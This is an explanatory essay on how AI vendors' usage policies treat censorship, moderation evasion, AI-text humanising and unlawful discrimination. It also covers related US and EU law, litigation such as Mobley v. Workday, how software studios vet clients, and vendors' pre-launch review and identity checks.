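Anthropic forbids customers to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", as it did in 2024. The same section excludes content moderation from its prohibitions. A social network can therefore use Claude to find posts that break its own rules, but a contractor can't use it to find posts that a ministry wants removed.

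The distinction depends on who wants the content removed, and sometimes both the network and a government do. A network may delete a post because a government ordered it to, and the policy doesn't specify whether the network is then acting "on behalf of" that government. A town council might ask the studio for software to hide abusive comments on its own Facebook page. Read literally, the policy would treat this as identifying content to censor for a government organisation, though most people would call it moderation. The exemption doesn't help much, because it permits moderation only if nobody uses it for a prohibited purpose, and censorship is one of those purposes. The council probably has a good case for hiding threats but a much weaker one for hiding complaints about itself.

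OpenAI's usage policy has no separate censorship clause, but it forbids using the company's services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", which could cover much of the same conduct. By contrast, Klyman found that two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, prohibited content "subverting state power" or "damaging the honor and interests of the state", in wording drawn from Chinese regulations.

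Helping someone avoid censorship is harder to reconcile with a ban on moderation evasion. An exiled journalist might ask for a tool that rewords news reports so that a Chinese social network won't delete them, which is technically the same tool the pill seller asked for. Anthropic's policy would bar the Chinese government from using Claude to identify the reports, but its clause on other platforms' guardrails, read literally, would also bar the journalist from using Claude to get them past the network's moderation. OpenAI's policy leaves more room, because the journalist could argue that accurate reports under a real name don't deceive readers.

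The studio's balanced clause has the same fault, since it refuses any system for getting content past a platform's rules. An exception for "content that a platform blocks because a government requires it" would be too broad, because the pill seller could say that the network rejects health claims only because advertising law requires it. A better exception would cover news, political opinion and religious material that is lawful where the studio works. There would still be arguments about what counts as news, but the studio could let the journalist's project go ahead while still refusing the adverts.

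### Making AI text read as human

Some customers want a tool that rewrites AI text to sound as if a person wrote it. A copywriter may want less stilted prose, while a student may want an essay that a university's detection software won't flag.

Anthropic's 2024 policy forbade "presenting results as human-generated", which, taken literally, could have covered a copywriter who delivered a lightly edited draft as their own. The current policy focuses on false identities and on people who think they are talking to a human. AI21 required that the first person to see the text know that a machine wrote it, but allowed that person to then present it as their own.

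The student's use is easier to classify, since OpenAI prohibits "academic dishonesty" and Anthropic prohibits submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Whether the policies cover the toolmaker depends more on their wording. OpenAI bans "any use for" academic dishonesty, which can include building software for it. Anthropic's rule uses the verbs "plagiarize" and "submit", and the toolmaker does neither. Anthropic might instead apply its clause about other platforms if the tool is meant to get text past a website that screens out machine-written submissions.

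A studio can usually tell from the specification which of the two products the client wants. Software that makes a draft clearer doesn't need to check the result against a detector. If the client wants the software to keep rewriting the text until it passes the detector, the client is asking for the same tool as the pill seller.

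## Systems that discriminate unlawfully

Clients rarely ask for discrimination, and software can discriminate without anyone intending it. The letting agent who wants applicants ranked partly by postcode may not know that this will rank people of one ethnic group lower, whereas the pill seller knows that the social network has rejected the adverts. A studio can therefore ask an honest client sensible questions, get truthful answers and still build something unlawful.

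### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because she is a woman, that is unlawful even if most of the people it accepts are women. An employer who knowingly uses a stand-in for an applicant's sex, such as attendance at a women's college, is also engaging in disparate treatment.

A disparate impact claim depends on the result of a practice. In US employment law, the argument has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice excludes a protected group at a markedly higher rate. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less effect on the group. A warehouse operator can require its forklift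 drivers to hold a licence even if this excludes a protected group at a higher rate, but it would have trouble defending the same requirement for a receptionist.

Software can also pick up stand-ins that nobody chose. A model trained on a firm's past hires learns whatever set those people apart, including traits unrelated to the work. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", as signs of poor health, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. On that theory, a tool could screen out disabled people even though nobody at the employer entered a diagnosis.

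### The four-fifths test

The usual first check for disparate impact in hiring is a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the rates at which two groups pass a selection stage. If the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher one, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group pass a screening tool, and 42 of 100 in another. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach it.

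This result is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. It isn't evidence of intent, and the employer may be able to justify the requirement behind the gap. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation here, because a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time if both groups were equally likely to pass. In smaller groups, one result can change the ratio substantially. With ten applicants in each group, six passes against four gives a ratio of 0.67, and one more pass in the lower-scoring group would raise it to 0.83.

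A ratio above 0.80 is no guarantee either. If 6,000 of 10,000 people pass in one group and 5,000 of 10,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.83, but chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 1,000 people. Small gaps also build up over several stages. A tool that filters CVs, scores a video and then ranks the remaining candidates might have a ratio of 0.90 at each stage but an overall ratio of about 0.73.

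The test is particularly weak when nearly everyone is accepted. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another passes easily, with a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the second group five times as often. Because the test only compares outcomes, it also can't detect an employer who hires in perfect proportion but rejects one person because of their race.

### What the usage policies require

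Anthropic's policy names discrimination and OpenAI's does not.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the usage policy name discrimination? | Yes | No |
| Who must review a high-stakes result? | A qualified person who can change it | A human |
| Must the customer tell the person affected that AI was involved? | Yes | No express rule |
| Which kinds of scoring does it ban? | Trustworthiness or social behaviour, without notice or consent | Social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |

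Anthropic forbids customers to engage in or promote discriminatory practices "on the basis of one or more protected attributes". The clause appears under a heading about violence and hateful behaviour, where an employer buying a hiring tool might not look. The listed attributes include caste and disability but not age, the subject of the largest claim against Workday. Age discrimination is probably still covered, because the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive.

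The phrase "on the basis of" fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. A customer whose tool unintentionally disadvantages a racial group could say that it made no decisions on the basis of race. Anthropic would then have to rely on its general ban on breaking the law, which covers disparate impact only where local law does.

Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses are more useful. They cover ranking rental applications, screening job candidates, scheduling workers' shifts, pricing insurance policies, setting credit limits and deciding eligibility for public benefits. Before anyone acts on the model's recommendation in these cases, a person with relevant training or experience must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the applicant that AI was involved. The letting agent's tool clearly falls under these rules, provided the model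 does the ranking.

However, the requirements don't apply where a customer uses the model to apply "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and the model exercises no judgement about the individual. If the agent writes a formula that deducts ten points for certain postcodes, and Claude only does the arithmetic, the agent doesn't have to follow the review and disclosure rules. The exclusion makes sense for tasks like sorting forms by date, but a crude formula can exclude a group of applicants as thoroughly as a sophisticated model can.

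No clause in OpenAI's current usage policy mentions discrimination. The closest bans are on interfering with people's human rights or their access to critical services, and on classifying individuals by their "personal traits". The second ban can't be meant literally, because it would stop an employer from ranking applicants on punctuality, while the same policy lets customers automate employment decisions as long as a human reviews them. The policy does not explain how to distinguish ordinary assessment from banned profiling.

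OpenAI's July 2025 guidance on ChatGPT agent is clearer and lists "discrimination based on protected attributes" among prohibited activities. The guidance was presumably meant to summarize the general rules, since OpenAI presents it as tips on complying with them. A customer who uses the same model through the API has to infer the prohibition. OpenAI could fix this by adding discrimination to the list in its general rules.

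OpenAI's ban on "inferring sensitive attributes" may make it harder to prevent discrimination. A studio can't calculate pass rates by ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which employers and landlords often don't record. Analysts commonly estimate it from surnames and addresses, but OpenAI's policy makes no exception for bias testing. Anthropic's narrower ban covers inferring race and similar traits from biometric data, so it would not prevent estimates from surnames. A studio that uses OpenAI's models could make the estimates with ordinary statistical software instead.

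### Whether human review catches bias

Both companies rely on a human reviewer to catch the model's errors, but the experimental evidence on biased recommendations is discouraging. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with an AI whose recommendations showed no racial bias. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some even followed recommendations they thought were poor.

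The participants were not recruiters choosing future colleagues. Professionals might be more careful, or they might be less careful because having many applications and little time gives them more reason to accept the ranking. The study found one modest remedy, which was to have people first take a test of their own unconscious associations. Those who did were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job.

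Disparate impact is a pattern across many decisions, so even a careful, well-trained reviewer can't detect it by looking at one decision at a time, as reviewers normally do. Each of the 58 rejections in the second group might look reasonable by itself. The reviewer would need to see the totals for both groups, which neither company requires anyone to calculate.

Anthropic also waives review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, though not for decisions about jobs, housing or credit. The waiver spares people needless delay. But if a tool automatically pays most claims from one group and refers most claims from another, the reviewer sees only the referred claims and could miss the disparity.

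Human review is still useful because a person can notice that the software misread a foreign qualification or confused two applicants with the same name, and because it gives applicants someone to complain to. But review is much better at correcting individual errors than at finding differences between groups, so a policy that relies on review alone doesn't address the harder problem of group differences.

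### Workday, SafeRent and Meta

Vendors have often argued that they can't be liable for discrimination because the customer makes the decision. The main test of that argument is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, the software company he sued instead of the employers that use its screening tools. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

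His first complaint failed in January 2024, when the court found that it did not support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He amended it, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

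Before ruling, the court asked the parties about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a service that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers might not know what the software does, in which case they would have no intent to discriminate. If the law covered only employers, the vendor, the only company that knew, might escape liability. The example is extreme, but it shows why the agency theory matters when vendors know more about their tools than their customers do.

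In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that in June 2026 she kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there. Workday says the allegations are false. It has also argued that federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive.

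On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

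Workday's point about the 112 employers is serious. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a rejection is poor evidence that software caused it. Workday's claim that it made no decisions is weaker. One of the disputed features scores how well an application matches a vacancy, and if a recruiter reads from the top of the ranked list and stops at fifty, the score determines who gets read. Showing whether older applicants fared worse would take data, and Bot Mutiny reports Workday's statement that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records obtained in the case don't contain it.

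SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, settled a comparable case in 2024. Two Black women who used housing vouchers had sued, alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guaranteed much of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but paid about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score. It could still score other applicants.

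In Meta's case the vendor's own system chose the audience for each advert. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's advertising tools let traits such as race and sex influence who was shown housing adverts. Because an advertiser could ask for a general audience and still reach a skewed one, a usage policy forbidding advertisers to discriminate would not have solved the problem. Under a 2022 settlement Meta paid a penalty of about $115,000, withdrew a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to make the audience that saw each housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it. The agreement was due to run until June 2026.

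Two of these three disputes ended in settlements and the third is undecided, so they are better evidence of what vendors can be sued for than of which cases they will lose. But Workday and SafeRent both tried to end their cases early by arguing that somebody else made the decision, and both failed.

### The law in the United States

The federal government has withdrawn from much of this area. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its guidance on hiring algorithms, which has since been deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

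An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private claimants can still sue over disparate impact. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed the theory in the Workday case. A vendor that now treats disparate impact law as no longer enforceable is therefore relying on federal agencies' restraint, which doesn't bind anyone else.

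States have taken different approaches. Since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

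The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on disclosure. Landlords and employers must give notice that they use automated technology in a decision. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for human review.

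The act defines that review more strictly than either vendor does. The reviewer must have training and authority, look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". But review under the act comes only after a refusal and only if the applicant asks, while Anthropic generally requires it before a high-risk decision takes effect.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of the testing and safety requirements. The criticism is sound as far as disparate impact goes. A rejected tenant who gets a clear explanation learns why the tool marked them down, but not that it marked down most people like them. The old law would have required someone to check for that pattern.

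For studios, the liability rules may matter more than the notices. The Colorado General Assembly provides that both developers and users can be liable under existing discrimination law, with fault divided between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A studio's written statement that its product is not for ranking tenants therefore has legal value, as long as the studio didn't set the product up to do so.

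The act also voids indemnities that shift liability for a company's own part in such discrimination, though it still allows insurance. In Colorado, the indemnity clause that protects a studio against a client's forged release would not protect it against the consequences of its own biased ranking.

The act also exempts a chatbot if nobody sells or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both permit such uses with human review, so their general policies don't obviously meet the second condition. A vendor that wants the exemption has a reason to prohibit these uses outright, even ones it could have supported safely.

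Early enforcement will probably be lenient. The attorney general has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this assurance isn't binding. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix violations that can be cured. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that they have "vastly different thresholds". A studio with clients in both states therefore can't assume that complying with one state's rules satisfies the other's.

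### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans a few discriminatory uses and regulates many more. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and systems that use biometric data to infer race, religion or sexual orientation. Several of OpenAI's privacy bans closely follow the Act's, including its exception for reading emotions at work for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's ban on classifying people by personal traits omits the Act's condition about unjustified treatment, which helps explain why the ban seems to cover ordinary job screening.

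The Act treats AI systems used for recruitment, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design for human oversight. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Private letting isn't itself on the list, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the agent's postcode ranking unless it also assessed applicants' creditworthiness. European equal-treatment law already applies to all of these systems.

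The Act is more helpful for testing than OpenAI's policy because it lets providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

### What a builder can do

The studio can't fix some requests by redesigning the system. If the letting agent wants to drop applicants with foreign-sounding names, for example, the studio should decline. Most cases are more like the postcode ranking, where the studio can reasonably start work if the client agrees to testing.

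Suppose the studio runs the ranking on 1,000 of the agent's past applications and counts who would have made the shortlist. The ratio between two ethnic groups' shortlisting rates is 0.70 with postcodes and 0.88 without them, and the ranking predicts missed rent equally well either way. The agent then has no good reason to keep the postcodes. If removing them makes the predictions noticeably worse, the studio should look for what the postcodes were a proxy for. An applicant's own record of paying rent is probably a better guide than the neighbours' records, and easier to defend.

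Deleting the obvious factor isn't always enough, because the model may reconstruct it from others, such as the distance to work or the name of a previous landlord. The studio has to retest the finished system, along with any human step that follows. If the agent's staff override the ranking mainly in favour of one group, the final ratio could be worse than the ratio the software produced.

Giving the second group a lower pass mark to bring the ratio up to 0.80 would itself be unlawful in US employment, because a 1991 statute bars employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race, sex or religion. The studio can instead change what the tool measures, as long as the tool treats the same result the same way for everyone.

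The information needed for testing should be kept separate from the ranking. The agent can ask applicants for their ethnicity on a separate, optional form, and the studio can match the answers to outcomes later. Some people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical, so the result will be an estimate. An estimate is still better than the records in the Workday case, which can't show how applicants of different ages fared.

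The studio should record what the tool is for, what data went into it, where it performs badly, how each group fared and which alternatives the studio tried. Colorado will require developers of these systems to give customers much of this information, though not the group results, and to keep records for at least three years. The studio also needs to repeat the tests when its supplier replaces the underlying model, because a new version may rank the same applicants differently.

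Some companies may prefer not to test because a claimant's lawyer may obtain the written results. But a studio that never tested can't show that it looked for a fairer alternative. The test also gives the studio a specific reason to refuse delivery if a client insists on keeping a ranking with a ratio of 0.70 and can't say what the postcodes add.

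## Vetting a project or customer before supply

A studio can test a ranking for bias only after building part of it, and by then it has signed a contract and spent some of the fee. It can ask most other questions before quoting a price. Refusing at that stage costs the studio little more than the lost sale, and the client can still change the plan cheaply.

### One request, from enquiry to decision

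Suppose a small software company asks the studio for an AI sales agent. The agent would find potential customers, email them in the founder's name and writing style, and answer their replies. Executives have long let assistants and copywriters write in their names, so the request could be innocent.

The studio first asks what the project is for. "To book demonstrations of our invoicing software" is a useful answer, unlike "growth", because the studio can try the software and see that it exists.

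It then asks who will be affected. Recipients may give a founder's personal note more attention than an advert, which is presumably why the client wants to use her name. The founder is affected too, since the agent might promise a discount in her name that the company doesn't offer.

The head of sales sent the request, so the studio needs the founder's own written consent. It should cover the first emails, the replies, and what happens if she leaves the company. Her consent doesn't bind the recipients, who haven't agreed to anything. Anthropic and OpenAI ban spam without defining it, so the studio also asks where the addresses came from and how people can opt out.

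Next, the studio considers where the messages will appear. The client wants email and LinkedIn. The studio agrees to email from the company's own domain but leaves out LinkedIn, whose developer terms restrict automation.

A fraudster who wanted to pose as a company's founder in emails to its customers would make almost the same request. So the studio looks the company up in a public register, phones the founder on a number it found independently, and asks the client to prove control of the email domain by adding a record to the domain's settings. These checks take perhaps an hour.

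It is still unclear whether the founder will send the emails herself or leave that to the agent. The person handling the sale shouldn't settle this, because they may earn commission on the job. If the agent sends emails signed by the founder and answers the replies itself, recipients will think they are writing to her. That breaks Anthropic's rules on bots that pass for human, and OpenAI could treat it as deceit. If she reads, corrects and sends each message herself, the software is only a drafting aid.

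A partner at the studio refuses the original plan in writing and offers two alternatives:

- The software drafts and the founder sends. At a minute per email, forty a day would take her forty minutes, so this version can't send thousands.
- The agent sends on its own, but every email opens by saying that it comes from an AI assistant writing on the founder's behalf.

Neither version may invent personal details. "I loved your talk in Lisbon" is a lie if the founder never heard the talk.

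An honest client can use the written explanation to see what to change. If a studio suspects fraud, it should probably decline the work in a single line, because the client could use an explanation to work out what to hide.

Three months later, the client asks the studio to have the same agent write as five satisfied customers. The studio refuses because the customers don't exist, even though the code would hardly change. Its approval covered one person, one product and one channel, and changing any of them requires another review. Changing suppliers also requires one, because a system that complied with OpenAI's policy might need a new disclosure on Claude.

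### What studios publish about work they decline

Some studios and software makers publish lists of work they won't do. Examples include *AI responsible use* (last reviewed in May 2026) from Loom, a studio that builds AI systems for businesses; *Responsible AI Principles* from Rogiq, which makes software for agencies; and *Responsible AI Commitment* from Cloudecomm, an e-commerce agency. *Our approach to ethics and how it guides our work* (2022) explains that the consultancy Faculty relies on principles instead of a list of uses.

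| Statement | Impersonation | Fraud | Moderation evasion | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom: work it declines | Consumer chatbots posing as human; deceptive media about public figures | Systems that mainly deceive their users | Not named | Not named |
| Rogiq: rules on deception | Deepfakes of real people | Fake reviews and testimonials | Not named | Not named |
| Cloudecomm: "We Never Do" list | Avatars posing as real people; digital twins without consent | Undisclosed AI testimonials | Not named | Not named |
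| Faculty: principles | Not named | General rules on law and exploitation | Not named | General rules on law and exploitation |

These companies name impersonation most readily, perhaps because clients have read about deepfakes. No statement in the table would rule out the pill seller's advert tool unless the pills were fraudulent. Discrimination gets some attention outside the lists. Loom requires human review of hiring and credit decisions, and turns down clients who want to launch without it.

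Loom's rule on deception also has a gap, because it protects only a system's "users". In the founder example, the user is arguably the sales team, which knows what the agent does. A studio that adopts a similar rule should extend it to anyone who receives the output.

Loom and Faculty both disclose who decides whether to accept a project. At Loom, one of the principals decides close cases before anyone signs a contract, and the company records the reasons internally. Faculty tests every project against its principles before contract and can refer doubtful ones to a panel of seven randomly appointed employees. Four of the seven are junior, and the membership changes every six months. Random selection makes it harder for a sales team to choose sympathetic reviewers. Individual employees at Faculty can also decline to work on a project.

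Another consultancy, KUNGFU.AI, lets employees argue for turning down work, and *KUNGFU.AI’s Ethics Charter* states that "we do turn down such work". Its staff have also considered giving each enquiry an ethics score based on a questionnaire, but *KUNGFU.AI's Approach to Ethics* notes that they could spend a lot of time vetting projects that would never have gone ahead. A studio can limit this waste by asking about purpose and consent on the first call and saving the full review for clients who are ready to sign.

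Very little is known about how vetting works in practice. No studio appears to publish a count of its refusals, so outsiders can't distinguish a studio that turns away ten clients a year from one that has never turned any away.

The better-documented refusals come from much larger companies. Google's cloud business considered a credit-scoring project, hoping for a foothold in a market it thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. A review committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously voted against it, Claims Journal (2021) reported. The committee concluded that a system trained on past lending patterns risked repeating discrimination, and decided to skip all creditworthiness deals until the problem was resolved. Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling the use "premature",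 according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

Neither client seems to have been dishonest. The reviewers objected to what the systems would probably do, which no identity check would have revealed. But both accounts came from the companies themselves, and companies have little reason to publicise the doubtful projects they accepted.

### OpenAI's application review

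When OpenAI opened its API to developers in June 2020, it initially required a "production review" before any application could go live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to handle misuse. A tool that could generate unlimited text from any prompt was harder to approve than one with a fixed subject, limits on length or a person checking the output.

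On its review form, OpenAI asked applicants for their intended customers, their safeguards and a description of no more than five lines. It also asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the application handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, more questions or "in some cases a turndown".

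In the developer guide *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) warned that the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. The submission form required a video of the application running, so developers had to build at least a working version before getting an answer.

By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT‑3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy shows that the company later ended its pre-launch review in two steps. On 25 October 2022 it let developers launch as soon as they had submitted an application, provided they complied with its policies. The simpler registration form still asked for a short video, the target users and any safety features. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration and said it would look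 for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a statement quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI appears never to have published figures that would test whether the change prevents misuse more effectively.

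Reviewers saw a description and a rehearsed demonstration, while monitoring shows what customers actually do. By March 2022, while it still reviewed applications before launch, OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Some of them may have been experimenting without ever applying to launch, but a launch review can't catch such users. The Poipet scammers, who used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, would have had no application to submit.

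But OpenAI also lost a useful way to check apps. A reviewer who knew that an app claimed to offer conversation with real people could compare that claim with the app's prompts. Without a registered purpose, an investigator has to infer the app's purpose from its traffic. The change also moved risk to developers. One contributor to *New Open AI App Review Process*, another forum thread, predicted that developers who broke the rules would probably lose the money they had invested.

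For the four uses, it would probably have been best to keep a short registration without making anyone wait for approval, as OpenAI did for those fifteen days. Honest developers would have spent a few minutes on it, and investigators would have had a statement to check. OpenAI's current policy again requires prior approval in a few areas, including national security and some resale of access, but not for voice cloning, bulk messaging or tools that rank job applicants.

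### Where prior approval survives

Microsoft still reviews particular uses of its more sensitive services before supplying them. Its *Limited Access* sets out the rules for custom voices, and it has similar rules for identifying or verifying people by their faces. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reviews only some customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced checks that mainly establish who the customer is.

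| Check | Who has to pass it | Does it approve a particular use? | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft custom voice and face recognition | Every customer for those features | Yes | 5–10 business days |
| Cohere production access | Customers who declare a sensitive use | Yes | Up to 72 business hours |
| OpenAI verification | Customers seeking certain products, features or models | No, but it may ask about intended use | None given |
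| Anthropic verification | Users who receive a prompt to verify | No | None given |

Microsoft's procedure for voices is the most thorough. The customer registers, chooses a use, and may use the voice only for purposes Microsoft approves. The customer must also promise that the speaker has given explicit written permission, and upload a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft reserves the right to compare that recording with the training audio. If the property firm applied, Microsoft could approve the voice only for telephone sales, but it would still be relying on the firm's word that the broadcaster had agreed to that use.

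Microsoft grants access to face recognition at its sole discretion and prohibits its use by or for US police departments. Software that only detects whether a picture contains a face needs no registration. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer in May 2026 that custom voices and avatars required manual approval, typically within one to two weeks.

Cohere's older *Usage Guidelines* required every developer to describe a use and have it approved, and banned catfishing, unsolicited email and one person writing under many seemingly independent identities. The ban on unsolicited email might well have ruled out the founder's sales agent. Now a customer accepts the terms, answers a question about sensitive uses and, if the answer is no, gets a production key immediately. If the answer is yes, Cohere may limit the key's capacity until its safety team approves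 the use. The 72 business hours could mean three working days or nine. Cohere's current usage policy doesn't list "sensitive" uses, so customers may struggle to know which answer is correct.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, requiring a government-issued ID to use some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes checks on businesses as well as individuals, which may include tax records, company registers and risk screening. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic may ask for a business's registration details, and for a photo ID and a live selfie from the person verifying it, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

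A property firm with no flats to sell could pass these checks if its registration and its director's passport were genuine. The checks help mainly after a ban, because the customer has to find another person's identity before starting again.

### Lying clients, small firms and privacy

Cohere's question shows how lying can defeat vetting, since a customer who lies gets a key at once while an honest one with a sensitive project waits for approval. Vendors can reduce the problem by asking for evidence that is harder to fake than an answer on a form, such as a recording of the speaker, a working product or control of a domain. Even a false answer has some value as evidence, because a client who stated in writing that a founder had consented can't later blame the studio for misunderstanding the project.

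Vetting is probably most useful with clients who haven't thought their plans through. The software company in the example wanted to make sales and didn't intend to defraud anyone, and two changes made its plan acceptable. A determined fraudster would have described the revised plan from the start and then tried to remove the disclosure.

A stronger objection is that vetting burdens small firms. Microsoft offers its restricted services only to "managed" customers, who work with its account teams, and doesn't accept requests to become one. A small firm can still apply and hope to be invited to an eligibility programme, but Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. This favours big companies for reasons that have little to do with whether the speaker consented.

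Automated checks can also leave little room for mistakes. A developer posting as ryanlldridge on OpenAI's forum submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of a physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, and the verification page offered no second attempt. OpenAI says it can't manually override results or give more details about a decision, though customers who fail keep their existing access. Anthropic's process, as described, is fairer because it allows several attempts and then lets people ask for help.

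Identity checks also require people to hand over sensitive data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about how Anthropic might store and use it. Anthropic says its contractor Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but doesn't train models on them. A revised privacy policy, due to take effect on 8 July 2026, also mentioned a template of the user's facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson saying that it applied to a small subset of flagged users and gave them a way to appeal, but the article gives no figure. Anthropic's help page describes broader uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks.

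Those safeguards may satisfy a software company, but an exiled journalist has good reason not to upload a passport anywhere, so vendors should reserve ID checks for cases where the person's identity matters, such as cloning a voice or returning after a ban. The studio in the founder example learned what it needed from a company register, a phone call and a change to the domain's settings, without asking for a passport or a face scan.

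## How reliably models refuse such requests

A client who passes the studio's checks by lying still needs a model to do the work. The model's refusals and the filters around it are the only checks that apply to every request before the client gets an answer.

### How a written rule becomes behaviour

Developers teach models to refuse mostly by training them on examples. Klyman cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4, in which the company removed some prohibited content from the text the model first learned from, then later trained the model to refuse certain direct requests. In this later stage, a developer might reward the model both for refusing to write a fake bank alert and for explaining how to recognise one. This training makes certain responses more likely, but it does not give the model a procedure for checking each request against the usage policy.

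Many vendors add classifiers, separate programs that sort text into what the vendor allows and what it blocks. Filters usually check the request first, then the model decides how to respond, and then more filters check the response, according to Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023 (Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management, 2025).

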